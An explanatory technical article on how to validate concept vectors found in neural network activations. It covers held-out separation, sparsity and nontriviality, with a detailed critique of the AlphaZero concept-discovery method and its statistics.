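# Evaluating discovered concept vectors: held-out separation, sparsity and nontriviality

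## Concept vectors and what it means to validate one

A concept vector is a direction in the space of a neural network's internal activations that researchers take to represent a concept, such as politeness in a language model or control of the centre in a chess program. The idea comes from interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute and how. Researchers can use the vector to measure how strongly the concept is present in an input, or to push the network's behaviour towards it. A few projects also search networks for concepts that people do not yet have words for.

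All of this depends on the direction corresponding to the concept, but any list of numbers of the right length is a direction. Researchers can defend a particular vector with three kinds of evidence: it orders new examples correctly (held-out separation), it puts its weight on few coordinates (sparsity), and it does better than a trivial direction would (nontriviality).

### Activations, scores and contrast pairs

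A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer has units that each produce one number for a given input, and the list of these numbers is the layer's activation. An activation can be treated as a point in activation space, which has one axis per unit. In real networks this space is very large. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studies a chess-playing transformer whose layers hold 1,024 numbers for each of 79 tokens. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) examines AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, including a layer with 16,384 units.

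A concept vector v is a list of numbers with as many entries as the activation z. The concept score is their dot product, v · z, which is calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Some researchers also divide by the lengths of both vectors, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. A high score means that the activation lies far along the direction of v. An activation has a score for every direction, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a typical activation as lying more or less far along thousands of directions at once.

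This example uses a made-up layer with three units, and the concept is politeness. Each pair consists of a polite request and a blunt version of it.

| Request | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score on v = (2.5, 0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, polite | 4 | 1 | 2 | 10.5 |
| Pair 1, blunt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Pair 2, polite | 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Pair 2, blunt | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Pair 3, polite | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5.5 |
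| Pair 3, blunt | 1 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

A contrast pair is two inputs meant to differ in the concept, and its difference vector is the positive activation minus the negative one. The difference vectors are (3, 0, 1) for pair 1 and (2, 1, −1) for pair 2, and v is their average. It orders both pairs correctly, but this is weak evidence for v because v was computed from them. In pair 3, which was not used to compute v, the blunt request scores higher than the polite one. Suppose that unit 2 tracks the length of a request. The polite request in pair 2 is slightly longer than the blunt one, so v gives length a small positive weight. In pair 3 the blunt request is much longer, so that small weight is enough to reverse the order.

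Researchers use pairs because subtraction cancels whatever the two members share, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Any differences remain, so the pairs need careful construction. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a shared setup and then two stories from it, one for a concept and one for its opposite, with everything else held constant. They treat the concept and its opposite together as defining a direction, because the same concept paired with a different opposite can yield a different vector.

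### Three ways of obtaining a vector

The simplest way to compute a concept vector is the difference of means, which subtracts the mean activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples: v = μ⁺ − μ⁻. It requires no training. With matched pairs, the result equals the average of the differences within each pair, so the v in the table is a difference-of-means vector.

Another method fits a linear classifier, which separates positive activations from negative ones with a flat boundary. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary. Been Kim and colleagues introduced this method in 2018 and called the vector a "concept activation vector". *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) traces a long line of work that builds on it.

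Schut and colleagues instead express the desired ordering as constraints, v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ for each pair of positive and negative activations compared, and use an optimiser to find the smallest vector that satisfies them all. They measure size by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, which tends to push many coordinates to exactly zero. Applied to pairs 1 and 2 above, with an added margin requiring each polite request to score at least 1 higher than its counterpart, this method gives (0.5, 0, 0). This vector ignores length and orders pair 3 correctly. However, one could just as easily invent a fourth pair in which unit 1 does not change and the sparse vector fails.

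The recipes generally return different directions, even from plentiful data. Suppose that the concept moves activations along one direction, an unrelated property moves them along another, and the two directions are not perpendicular. If the unrelated property has the same average in both groups, subtracting the means removes it and leaves the concept's direction. A classifier instead looks for the direction that separates the groups with the fewest errors. That direction tilts away from the unrelated variation, even though activations do not move that way when the concept changes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the classifier's direction a filter and the difference of means a pattern, and argues that the pattern is the better choice for specifying a concept. On Waterbirds, an image benchmark in which bird type correlates with background,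 results improved steadily as the direction moved from filter to pattern. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) had similarly found that, for true and false statements, difference-of-means directions classified about as well as trained probes but had more causal influence on the model's outputs. Two vectors can therefore separate the groups equally well but have different effects when added to an activation.

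### The assumption that concepts are linear

Each recipe depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that the network encodes the concept as a direction. Schut and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption, but defend it by noting that linear methods have already extracted a range of complex concepts from networks in several domains.

The linear representation hypothesis can fail. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form, in which networks represent all features linearly, from a weak form, in which they represent some features linearly, and list counterexamples to the strong form. Language models represent the days of the week on a circle, and no single direction can capture that order because Monday follows Sunday. The numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral, and some recurrent networks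 encode a token's position in concentric shells. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but retains linear analysis for the many concepts that a direction approximates well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation rather than a law.

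Whether a search finds a concept vector can depend on how the researcher describes the concept. Lee and colleagues discuss a small model trained on games of Othello. Linear classifiers reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy at identifying whether a square held a black or a white stone, but 99 percent at distinguishing "my stone" from "your stone". A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the concept, since the researcher may have used the wrong description. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that even when a flat boundary separates two classes, there may be no consistent direction for manipulating the concept. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is only well defined for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset, and the same restriction applies to any claim about a single concept vector.

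### What "valid" can mean

A researcher who calls a concept vector valid may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not establish the others.

The weakest claim is that new inputs with the concept score higher along the vector than new inputs without it. We call this readability.

Specificity is the stronger claim that the vector stands for this concept and no other. Schut's Oxford thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), examines how specificity fails. A vector for "sky" is entangled with "blue" if it also scores blue things without any sky higher than things that are not blue. A vector for "blue" may still be free of "sky". Scherbakov and colleagues found that vectors fitted to only 8 stories per pole separated held-out stories well. The median probability that a random positive story outscored a random negative one was 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the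 model. Yet two vectors for the same concept, each fitted to its own 8 stories per pole, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, meaning they were more than 60 degrees apart. With 128 stories per pole, the cosine rose above 0.9. Sampling noise probably explains most of the disagreement at 8 stories, but the vectors separated held-out stories well even with too little data to determine the concept's direction.

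A further claim is that the network uses the direction, meaning that its later computation draws on it to produce an output. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, treats information and use as separate criteria for saying that part of a network represents a property. She adds a third criterion, misrepresentation, to account for a system's failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this third criterion on the ground that even a mostly inaccurate representation can support success at a task. A network can carry information that it does not use for a given output. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports features from which one can reliably decode the quality of a detected event, but removing or overwriting them did not change the network's estimate of the particle's direction.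 Evidence of use also doesn't show that a vector represents only one concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that a vector that reliably steers behaviour may combine several.

Held-out separation is the share of new contrast pairs in which the positive member scores higher, and it is direct evidence of readability. Sparsity measures how much a vector concentrates its weight on a few coordinates of a stated basis (a chosen set of axes, such as the network's individual units). It is only indirect evidence of specificity. Dropping unit 2 from the politeness vector removed the influence of length, but a unit need not represent only one concept, and Schut notes that networks often pack more features into a layer than it has units.

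To be nontrivial, the vector has to outperform directions that are zero, random, memorised from the fitting data, superficial (request length, for instance) or already known. The zero vector is a relevant comparison because it gives every activation the score 0 and so satisfies every constraint of the form v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ with equality. Outperforming these alternatives strengthens the case for readability, and outperforming the superficial and known ones also helps with specificity.

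None of these criteria tests whether the model uses the vector. Testing that requires adding the vector to the activations (amplification) or removing their component along it (ablation), then checking whether the outputs change.

### Labelled and discovered concepts

Most concept vectors begin with a label. For example, someone decides to look for honesty, collects honest and dishonest examples, and fits a direction to them. The 1,036 vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues also began with labels, and the only human input for each pair of poles was a one-sentence description. Because the label comes first, a test on new examples has a right answer that was fixed before anyone computed the vector.

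A discovered concept has no label at the start. In the AlphaZero study, each pair consists of a positive example from the line of play AlphaZero chose and a negative example from a line its search rated as inferior. The optimiser finds a vector that separates the two, and researchers interpret the vector afterwards. This procedure yields many candidates. Schut and colleagues discarded 97.6 percent of theirs because a weaker network did not learn enough from them, then 27.1 percent of the rest because they were not novel enough, which left roughly 17 in every thousand.

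A search on that scale makes a good test result weaker evidence. If a thousand worthless directions each have a 50% chance of ordering any given pair correctly, the chance that a particular one gets ten independent test pairs right is 1 in 1,024, so on average about one of the thousand will have a perfect score. A researcher who picks that direction and reports its score on the same ten pairs has used them for selection, even though they were held out from fitting. Using labelled concepts does not entirely avoid this problem. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) defines its candidate directions by label, token position, fitting method and model component, and each further option increases the number of vectors from which a researcher could pick the best.

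Researchers differ over which evidence matters most. Some favour held-out separation because it tests a prediction that new data could prove wrong, and because Schut and colleagues found that amplifying vectors with higher test accuracy improved AlphaZero's puzzle-solving more. One argument for sparsity is that Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge with irrelevant information removed, so a vector spread over thousands of coordinates has not yet isolated one. Others would rule out trivial directions first, as *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tries to do by running the same ablation on ten random directions as a control for every concept and model. *Line of Sight* (2025) holds that a direction must be shown to affect a model's outputs before anyone can conclude that the model uses it to represent a concept.

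## The AlphaZero method: sparse vectors that separate pairs of positions

AlphaZero became stronger than any human player without studying human games, and Schut and colleagues wanted to extract ideas from it that grandmasters do not already have. Their method combines separation and sparsity in one calculation. Among all the vectors that order pairs of chess positions correctly, it looks for the one with the smallest total weight. The published equations leave out the third criterion, nontriviality, so taken literally, their best solution is a vector of zeros, which does not represent any concept.

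Schut, Tomašev and colleagues described the method in a 2023 preprint and published a revised account in PNAS, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). Schut's thesis also has a chapter on the work. The three accounts share the main equations but differ in some details that affect how to read the results.

### The optimisation problem

For each concept vector v, Schut and colleagues set up a separate problem:

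minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to the concept constraints.

Here ‖v‖₁ is the L1 norm, |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|, and d is the number of units in the layer. Each constraint is an inequality under which one activation should score higher than another. The team minimises the norm to enforce the part of its definition that requires a concept to contain nothing irrelevant.

The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. It can also be written as a linear programme, one of the easiest kinds of optimisation problem to solve. Each weight becomes the difference of two non-negative numbers, vᵢ = pᵢ − qᵢ, and the objective is to minimise the sum of all the pᵢ and qᵢ. At the minimum, at least one number in each pair is zero, so the sum equals the L1 norm. The objective and the constraints are both linear. Schut and colleagues used a standard solver through cvxpy, a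 Python library for convex optimisation.

### Static concepts

A static concept can be recognized from a single position. In Schut's driving example, "the car is on the highway" is static, while "the car is accelerating" is dynamic because recognizing it requires a sequence of moments. In chess, "space" is static because a player can infer it from the pawn structure of one position.

For a static concept the researchers need positions labelled as having or lacking it. The constraints are

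v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ for every positive activation z⁺ and every negative activation z⁻.

Pairing each of 80 positive positions with each of 80 negative positions gives 6,400 inequalities. Together they require every positive position to score at least as high as every negative one, so a single cut-off can separate the groups.

A footnote in the thesis equates a larger dot product with a larger cosine similarity, which holds only when the two activations have the same length. For example, if v = (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) has a dot product of 3 with v and a cosine similarity of 0.6, while (2, 0) has a dot product of 2 and a cosine similarity of 1. The constraints compare dot products, so an activation can satisfy them partly by being longer.

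The PNAS article describes static constraints differently. Schut and colleagues give v · z ≥ 0 as an example of a supervised constraint, applied to positions known to contain the concept, with no negative examples. This is a much weaker requirement. Many networks replace negative activations with zero. In a layer that does this, any vector without negative weights satisfies v · z ≥ 0 for every input, so it can meet the constraint without distinguishing positions with the concept from positions without it.

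### Dynamic concepts

For concepts without labels, the team took positive and negative examples from AlphaZero's search. AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible moves and replies from the current position. The network suggests moves and estimates how good each resulting position is, and the search visits promising branches more often.

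The positive examples are the positions along the line that AlphaZero prefers, x₁⁺, x₂⁺, …, x_T⁺, where T is the depth of the line. The negative examples come from a line in the same tree that the search rated as inferior, either because its estimated value was lower or because the search visited it less. The preprint gives thresholds for choosing these lines: a gap of 0.20 in estimated value, and 10 percent of visits. The basic constraints are

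v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every depth t ≤ T.

The method therefore compares a position at depth 3 of the preferred line only with the position at depth 3 of the inferior line. This requirement is easier to satisfy than the static one, which compares every positive with every negative. If scores drift upwards as a line gets longer, the drift affects both sides of each comparison.

AlphaZero may choose a line because it increases something useful, such as the activity of the pieces, or because it avoids something harmful, such as losing a piece. Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality for the harmful case. Reversing every inequality in a problem turns each solution v into −v, so this choice affects only the sign of the vector. AlphaZero may also have picked arbitrarily between two equally good lines, so they exclude pairs with similar values and visit counts. When a concept matters only to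 the player carrying out the plan, they apply the constraint at every second depth.

One inferior line leaves many possible vectors, so the full method adds inferior lines that begin at different points:

v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_{t,j}⁻ for every t ≤ T and j ≤ T̃.

The index j marks the step where the inferior line starts, and T̃ is generally T − 5 so that each line is deep enough to compare. The team expected the extra comparisons to reduce noise and make v less likely to mix several concepts.

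To find new concepts, Schut and colleagues generated 1,308 AlphaZero self-play games from a varied set of openings. They then looked for positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves and where the stronger version's evaluation also changed as a result. This left 3,974 positions, each with its own optimisation problem. Each candidate vector is therefore based on many comparisons but only one starting position. They accept that some of these vectors may apply only to a single chess position.

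### Why the zero vector solves the printed problem

The zero vector gives every activation a score of 0, so it meets every constraint with equality. It is also the only vector with an L1 norm of 0, the smallest possible, so it is the unique solution to the problem as printed, whatever the data.

Adding more positions or more inferior lines cannot change this, because the zero vector satisfies the new inequalities too. It also satisfies the reversed inequalities and the version in the PNAS article, v · z ≥ 0.

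Held-out data may not expose the problem. Schut measures how often the concept constraints hold on positions left out of the fitting. The zero vector ties on every pair, so it scores 100% if the test uses the constraint as printed, with ≥, 0% if the positive example must score strictly higher, and 50%, the same as guessing, if each tie counts as half a success. A reported accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also say how they counted ties.

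The flaw would also affect later steps. Schut and colleagues illustrate a discovered concept with "prototypes", positions where the concept constraints hold between the preferred line and an inferior one. Every position would qualify for the zero vector, so its prototypes would be no different from randomly chosen positions.

The vectors that the team amplified cannot have been exactly zero, because the amplification formula divides by the length of v. Something in the implementation kept them away from zero, but the preprint, the main text of the PNAS article and the thesis chapter give no margin or other condition that would do this, so the printed equations alone do not show what the team ran. The PNAS article leaves the supervised validation to a supplementary appendix, and the team could not share AlphaZero's code or games because they are proprietary.

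Numerical solvers return approximate answers, so when the exact solution is zero, a solver may return weights of around 10⁻⁹. A strict test on such a vector would mostly measure rounding error, and the accuracy could look like that of an ordinary weak concept. Reporting the norm of v beside its accuracy makes these near-zero vectors easy to spot.

### Fixing the scale

The usual repair is a margin, the minimum gap between scores used in the politeness example:

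v · (z⁺ − z⁻) ≥ 1.

The zero vector now fails every constraint, since 0 is less than 1. Replacing ≥ with > in the original constraints would also exclude the zero vector, but the problem would then have no solution. If v orders all the pairs strictly, so does v/2, which has half the norm, and repeated halving brings the norm arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it. The order of two scores depends only on the direction of v, while the L1 norm also depends on its length, so minimising the norm without a fixed scale mostly shrinks the vector.

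The required gap of 1 is arbitrary, since requiring a gap of 10 would multiply the solution by 10 without changing its direction. Solving the repaired problem, which minimises the L1 norm at a fixed gap, gives the same direction as fixing the L1 norm at 1 and maximising the smallest gap over all the fitted pairs. If a vector with norm 1 has a smallest gap of γ, dividing it by γ makes its smallest gap 1 and its norm 1/γ, so the largest γ gives the smallest norm. Support vector machines, a standard family of classifiers, also minimise a norm at a fixed gap, though usually a different one.

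Consider a made-up layer with two units and two contrast pairs, whose difference vectors are (2, 1) and (2, −1). The first unit rises by 2 in both pairs, while the second rises in one and falls in the other. Writing v = (a, b), the constraints are

2a + b ≥ 1 and 2a − b ≥ 1.

Adding the inequalities gives 4a ≥ 2, so a ≥ 0.5. The norm |a| + |b| is therefore at least 0.5, and it equals 0.5 only when a = 0.5 and b = 0. The solution is v = (0.5, 0), which gives zero weight to the unit whose sign was inconsistent.

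In this example, the four held-out pairs have difference vectors (1, 3), (3, −2), (−1, 2) and (2, 0). The vector (0.5, 0) gives gaps of 0.5, 1.5, −0.5 and 1, so it orders three of the four pairs correctly. The table compares it with the zero vector and with a copy one tenth as long.

| Vector | L1 norm | Fitted pairs that meet the printed constraint | Fitted pairs that meet the margin | Held-out score, ties count | Held-out score, strict |
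|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 100% | 0% |
| (0.05, 0) | 0.05 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 75% | 75% |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 75% | 75% |

When ties count as successes, the zero vector scores higher than the informative vector. The two nonzero vectors have the same direction, so they give identical predictions, and the margin only stops the solver from choosing the shorter one. The held-out test checks for the correct order, not for a gap of 1. If it also required the gap, the first held-out pair would fail even though its order is correct.

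The L1 norm can keep an inconsistent unit. Suppose the difference vectors are (0, 1) and (2, −1). The second unit again changes sign, but the first pair differs in no other unit, so its constraint forces b ≥ 1. The other constraint then forces a ≥ 1, and the solution is (1, 1). If the first pair was mislabelled, that error doubled the number of nonzero weights. The L1 norm can also drop a consistent unit. If both difference vectors are (2, 1), the second unit rises in both pairs, but the solution is (0.5, 0) because the first unit achieves the same gap with less weight.

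With a margin, the constraints may have no solution, which cannot happen with the printed constraints. For example, no vector can give both of the difference vectors (2, 1) and (−2, −1) a positive score. The usual remedy is to let pairs miss the margin and minimise ‖v‖₁ plus C times the total shortfall, where the researcher chooses C. If C is too small, the solution is again the zero vector. In the example with (2, 1) and (2, −1), the zero vector misses the margin by 1 on each pair, so its objective value is 2C. The vector (0.5, 0) meets the margin on both pairs, and its objective value is 0.5. The zero vector therefore has the lower value whenever C is below 0.25, so researchers still need to check that v is not zero.

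### Held-out results for known concepts

Before looking for new concepts, Schut's team tested whether the method could recover ones that chess players already know. They fitted each vector on 80 percent of the positions and measured how often the constraints held on the other 20 percent. Success on the fitted positions would have been weak evidence, because in a layer with 16,384 units, some vector can almost always separate a few hundred activations, whatever their labels.

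The concepts came from several datasets. The simplest concept is whether a certain piece is on the board. Others are the features that Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, uses to evaluate positions, such as space and king safety. The Strategic Test Suite groups puzzles by theme, such as "square vacancy", with 100 positions for each theme and a list of moves that solve each puzzle. The opening datasets use standard sequences of first moves. Schut treats pieces and Stockfish features as static concepts, and puzzle themes and openings as dynamic ones.

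Testing all the layers would have taken too much computation, so she chose four near the network's outputs. Layer 19 is the last layer before the network splits into a part that suggests moves and a part that evaluates the position. Layer 20 is in the part that evaluates the position, and layer 23 is in the part that suggests moves. Each entry below is the average share of held-out constraints that a dataset's vectors satisfied.

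| Dataset | Type | Layer 19 (16,384 units) | Layer 20 (64 units) | Layer 21 (256 units) | Layer 23 (16,384 units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces | Static | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Stockfish features | Static | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Strategic puzzles | Dynamic | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Openings, general | Dynamic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Openings, by line | Dynamic | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

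Schut concludes from these results that the vectors capture the intended concepts. The evidence is strongest for the pieces, but these are also the easiest concepts, because the board is part of the network's input. The Stockfish features are harder, and their vectors satisfy roughly three quarters of the held-out constraints. An uninformative nonzero vector would be expected to satisfy half, so this is well above chance, but it is weak evidence that a vector has captured king safety.

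The puzzle score of 0.92 does not show that AlphaZero represents strategic themes more clearly than it represents Stockfish's features, because the two were tested with different constraints. The static constraints used for Stockfish's features compare each positive position with every negative one. The dynamic constraints used for the puzzles compare positions at the same depth of two lines, so the vector has to separate better play from worse play. A vector that tracked how well the game was going might satisfy many of these constraints without representing the theme of the puzzle.

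The vectors for general openings score 1.00 at all four layers, but a zero vector would too if ties counted as successes. The vectors may well be this accurate, as an opening leaves an easily recognisable arrangement of pawns and pieces, but the score alone is not enough to show it. For the results by opening line, the thesis gives standard errors of 0.13 and 0.14 for averages of 0.99. Scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.99 cannot have a standard deviation much above 0.1, and the standard error should be smaller still. Those figures are either mistakes or on another scale, perhaps percentage points.

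Averages also hide some complete failures. In the concept-by-concept results of the preprint, Schut and colleagues report scores of 0.0 at layer 19 for two knight concepts and one king-safety concept. These are presumably Stockfish features, since the piece average of 0.99 is too high to include any zeros. A vector unrelated to the concept should get about half of the comparisons right by luck, so a score of 0.0 requires either a vector that gets all of them backwards or something that is not a working vector. The zero vector would score 0.0 under strict counting, and so would a failed calculation that the software recorded as zero. We cannot tell from the scores which of these happened. If the Stockfish average includes these rows, the other features averaged somewhat more than 0.76.

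The puzzle results contain a smaller discrepancy, which the preprint does not explain. The scores for individual themes average more than the 0.92 in its summary. The preprint also gives the data split as 80/20 in one place and 90/10 in another, so a theme with 100 positions has either 20 or 10 test positions. If a vector is right on 92 percent of positions in the long run, its measured score has a standard error of about 6 percentage points with 20 independent test positions and about 9 with 10, so a 10-point gap between two themes may not reflect a real difference. Drawing many comparisons from each position does not reduce this error much, because those comparisons share most of the same board.

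The method needs little data for simple concepts. When Schut varied the number of training positions and averaged the results over ten random seeds, as few as 10 examples often brought accuracy for piece concepts close to its level with the full training set. Accuracy was somewhat lower in layer 20. She speculates that the network may merge simple concepts by the time it estimates a position's value, for example by encoding "bishop or knight" instead of "bishop".

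All of these scores are for concepts whose labels or themes were known in advance. The vectors from the 3,974 positions had no labelled test set, so the team used the learning and novelty filters described earlier to choose among them.

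## The case for held-out separation as the main evidence

A bad concept vector can fail a held-out separation test. If it reflects only accidents of the fitting data, it should get about half of the new pairs right, though some datasets have a higher baseline. A count well above the baseline is therefore evidence that the vector reflects more than those accidents.

The test also doesn't depend on a theory of what a concept is. Schut and colleagues think of a concept as a minimal unit of knowledge, while Scherbakov and colleagues think of it as one end of a contrast, but both groups could run the same count on the same pairs and would have to accept the result. Sparsity is less neutral, because its value depends on the basis the researcher picks.

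Test accuracy also predicted how much amplification helped on the AlphaZero puzzles, so Schut and colleagues consider it a good proxy for how well a vector captures a concept's meaning. This is suggestive, but the published scores vary too little to allow much comparison, since at layer 19 twelve of the fourteen themes scored 1.0 and the other two scored 0.9.

### Why success on the fitting data proves little

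Suppose a researcher has m contrast pairs and writes their difference vectors as the rows of a matrix D. A vector v orders every pair correctly, with a margin of 1, if Dv = u, where u is a column of ones. When the rows are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others, this equation always has a solution:

v = Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹u.

Swapping the labels of a pair only flips the sign of its row, so the rows stay linearly independent. With 100 pairs, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to choose which member of each pair counts as positive, and a perfect vector exists for every one. Because wrong labels can be fit as perfectly as the true ones, a perfect fit is not evidence that the labels mean anything.

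In 1965 the engineer Thomas Cover worked out what happens when there are more points than dimensions. His function-counting theorem concerns N points in d dimensions that lie in general position. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) defines this to mean that every subset of at most d points is linearly independent. The theorem gives the number of ways to label the points so that some vector scores every positive point above zero and every negative point below zero. In the form that *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) uses, with B(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, it is

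C(N, d) = 2 × [B(N−1, 0) + B(N−1, 1) + … + B(N−1, d−1)].

The proof adds one point at a time. Given a separable labelling of the first N points, the next point can take either label if some separating boundary can pass exactly through it, and only one label otherwise. There are C(N, d−1) labellings that allow both, because a boundary that must pass through a given point has one dimension less to move in. Each of these adds one extra labelling to the count, so C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1). For three points in a layer with two units, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 of the 8 labellings.

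The formula gives all 2ᴺ labellings when N is no larger than d, and exactly half of them when N is 2d. Cover and Efron state the same count for sign constraints on dot products, the form that applies to difference vectors.

The static constraints require a single cut-off between positive and negative positions, which works like one extra dimension. In the AlphaZero layer with 16,384 units, the limit is therefore 16,385 points. A set of 100 positive and 100 negative chess positions is far below that, so if the points are in general position, some vector separates them under any labelling. Cover also showed that when n points lie in at least n − 1 dimensions, each possible ordering of them occurs along some direction, so one direction in this layer would rank the 200 positions by the surname of the player with White.

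Real activations occupy only part of the layer's space. Schut and colleagues found that the layer 19 activations for 17,184 positions from human games span 7,857 dimensions, and those for the same number of positions from AlphaZero's own games span 8,269. Cover's theorem still holds inside such a subspace, with the smaller dimension in place of d (*Statistical learning theory of structured data*), and 200 activations are far fewer than that dimension too. Points that are not in general position have fewer separable labellings (*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, 2026), so a researcher can compute the rank of the matrix of 200 activations. If the rank is 200, every labelling is separable.

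In a small layer, by contrast, perfect separation of the fitting data can be real evidence of a pattern. AlphaZero's layer 20 has 64 units, and a large-number approximation from the university notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* implies that fewer than one in a million random labellings of 200 positions would be separable there. An 80/20 split leaves 160 of those positions for fitting, which raises the share to about 1 in 100. Separating the training data can therefore be strong evidence or none, depending on the number of examples and the size of the layer.

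In the large layer, fitting the original pairs perfectly also does not determine how a vector orders a new pair. If the new difference vector is linearly independent of the fitted ones, some vectors that fit perfectly order the new pair correctly and others order it backwards. Regular success on new pairs therefore has to come from something they have in common with the fitted pairs.

### Matched-pair and all-pairs accuracy

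Matched-pair accuracy and all-pairs accuracy both count held-out successes, but they can give quite different numbers. Suppose three held-out pairs have scores (1, 0), (11, 10) and (21, 20), with the positive member first. The positive member scores higher in every pair, so matched-pair accuracy is 3/3. All-pairs accuracy compares each positive with all three negatives. Here 1 exceeds only 0, 11 exceeds 0 and 10, and 21 exceeds all three, so all-pairs accuracy is 6/9.

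Matched-pair accuracy supports the claim that adding the concept raises the score if the rest of the input stays the same. In the example, it always does. But the concept adds only 1 point, while the score varies by 10 points between pairs for some other reason, perhaps topic. A monitor that flagged high scores would mostly be detecting that other factor.

A monitor needs a score that ranks unrelated inputs by the concept, and all-pairs accuracy measures how well a score does this. If ties count as half, all-pairs accuracy equals the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive outscores a randomly chosen negative. Even with a perfect AUC, the researcher has to choose a cut-off, and a cut-off chosen on one dataset may be wrong for another.

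All-pairs accuracy can be higher than matched-pair accuracy. If the first number in each pair should be larger, the pairs (10, 11) and (20, 1) get one of the two matched comparisons right, but three of the four possible comparisons.

The AlphaZero datasets use both designs. For the piece concepts, Schut and colleagues took 100 grandmaster positions and made each negative by deleting the piece, leaving the rest of the board unchanged. For Stockfish's features, they took the top 5 percent of 30,000 positions as positives and paired them at random with positions from the other 95 percent. Accuracy on these random pairs estimates all-pairs accuracy, because each pair is drawn from all possible combinations.

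This complicates the comparison between 0.99 for pieces and 0.76 for Stockfish features at layer 19. If the piece score is based on matched pairs, some of the gap may come from the pairing rather than the vectors. The preprint's formula gives both members of a piece pair the same index, which suggests matched pairs, but the text calls this the general static formulation, which would mean all pairs.

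Counting all pairs can also make a test look larger than it is. Twenty-five positive and 25 negative stories yield 625 comparisons from only 50 stories, and one odd story affects 25 comparisons. Error bars should therefore come from resampling stories or whole pairs.

### How many test pairs are enough

A worthless vector with a 50% chance of getting each of ten independent pairs right will get at least nine right with probability 11/1024, or about 1.1%, because there are ten ways to miss exactly one pair and one way to miss none. A researcher testing one vector could therefore reasonably call 9 out of 10 a good result, but one testing 1,000 worthless candidates should expect about 11 of them to do as well by chance.

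The same pass mark of 90 percent is much harder to reach by luck in a larger test:

| Test pairs | Pairs needed for 90% | Chance that a worthless vector passes | Expected passes among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 11 |
| 20 | 18 | 0.02% | 0.2 |
| 50 | 45 | about 2 in a billion | 0.000002 |

The Bonferroni correction, the strictest of the common corrections for testing many candidates, divides the accepted risk of error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false pass among 1,000 candidates below 5 percent, a candidate must score so well that the chance of doing at least as well by luck is below 0.00005. Ten pairs are too few, because even a perfect score has about a 0.001 chance of happening by luck. With fifteen pairs, the minimum, the vector would have to order every pair correctly. With 50 pairs, 39 correct would be enough.

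A larger test is also less likely to reject a good vector. A vector that is right 80 percent of the time in the long run has only a 38 percent chance of getting at least nine out of ten, but a 71 percent chance of getting at least 39 out of 50, even though a worthless vector is much less likely to reach the second score than the first.

When the aim is a shortlist, researchers can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of worthless vectors among those that pass. If 100 of 1,000 candidates get at least nine out of ten, and luck would account for up to 11 of them, then roughly a tenth of the shortlist is probably worthless. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the candidates by the probability of doing at least as well by luck, lowest first. It accepts them down to the last rank k at which that probability is no more than k/1,000 times the share of worthless vectors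 the researchers will tolerate.

The AlphaZero results for known concepts do well on this kind of check. In the preprint's breakdown, 44 of the 96 Stockfish features scored 0.9 or more at layer 19. The scores are given to one decimal place, which may mean that each feature was tested on ten pairs, or may just be rounding. If there were ten independent pairs per feature and a 50% baseline, about one of the 96 features would score that high by chance. Most of the 44 vectors must therefore be picking up something, though we can't tell from the breakdown which one or two might be flukes.

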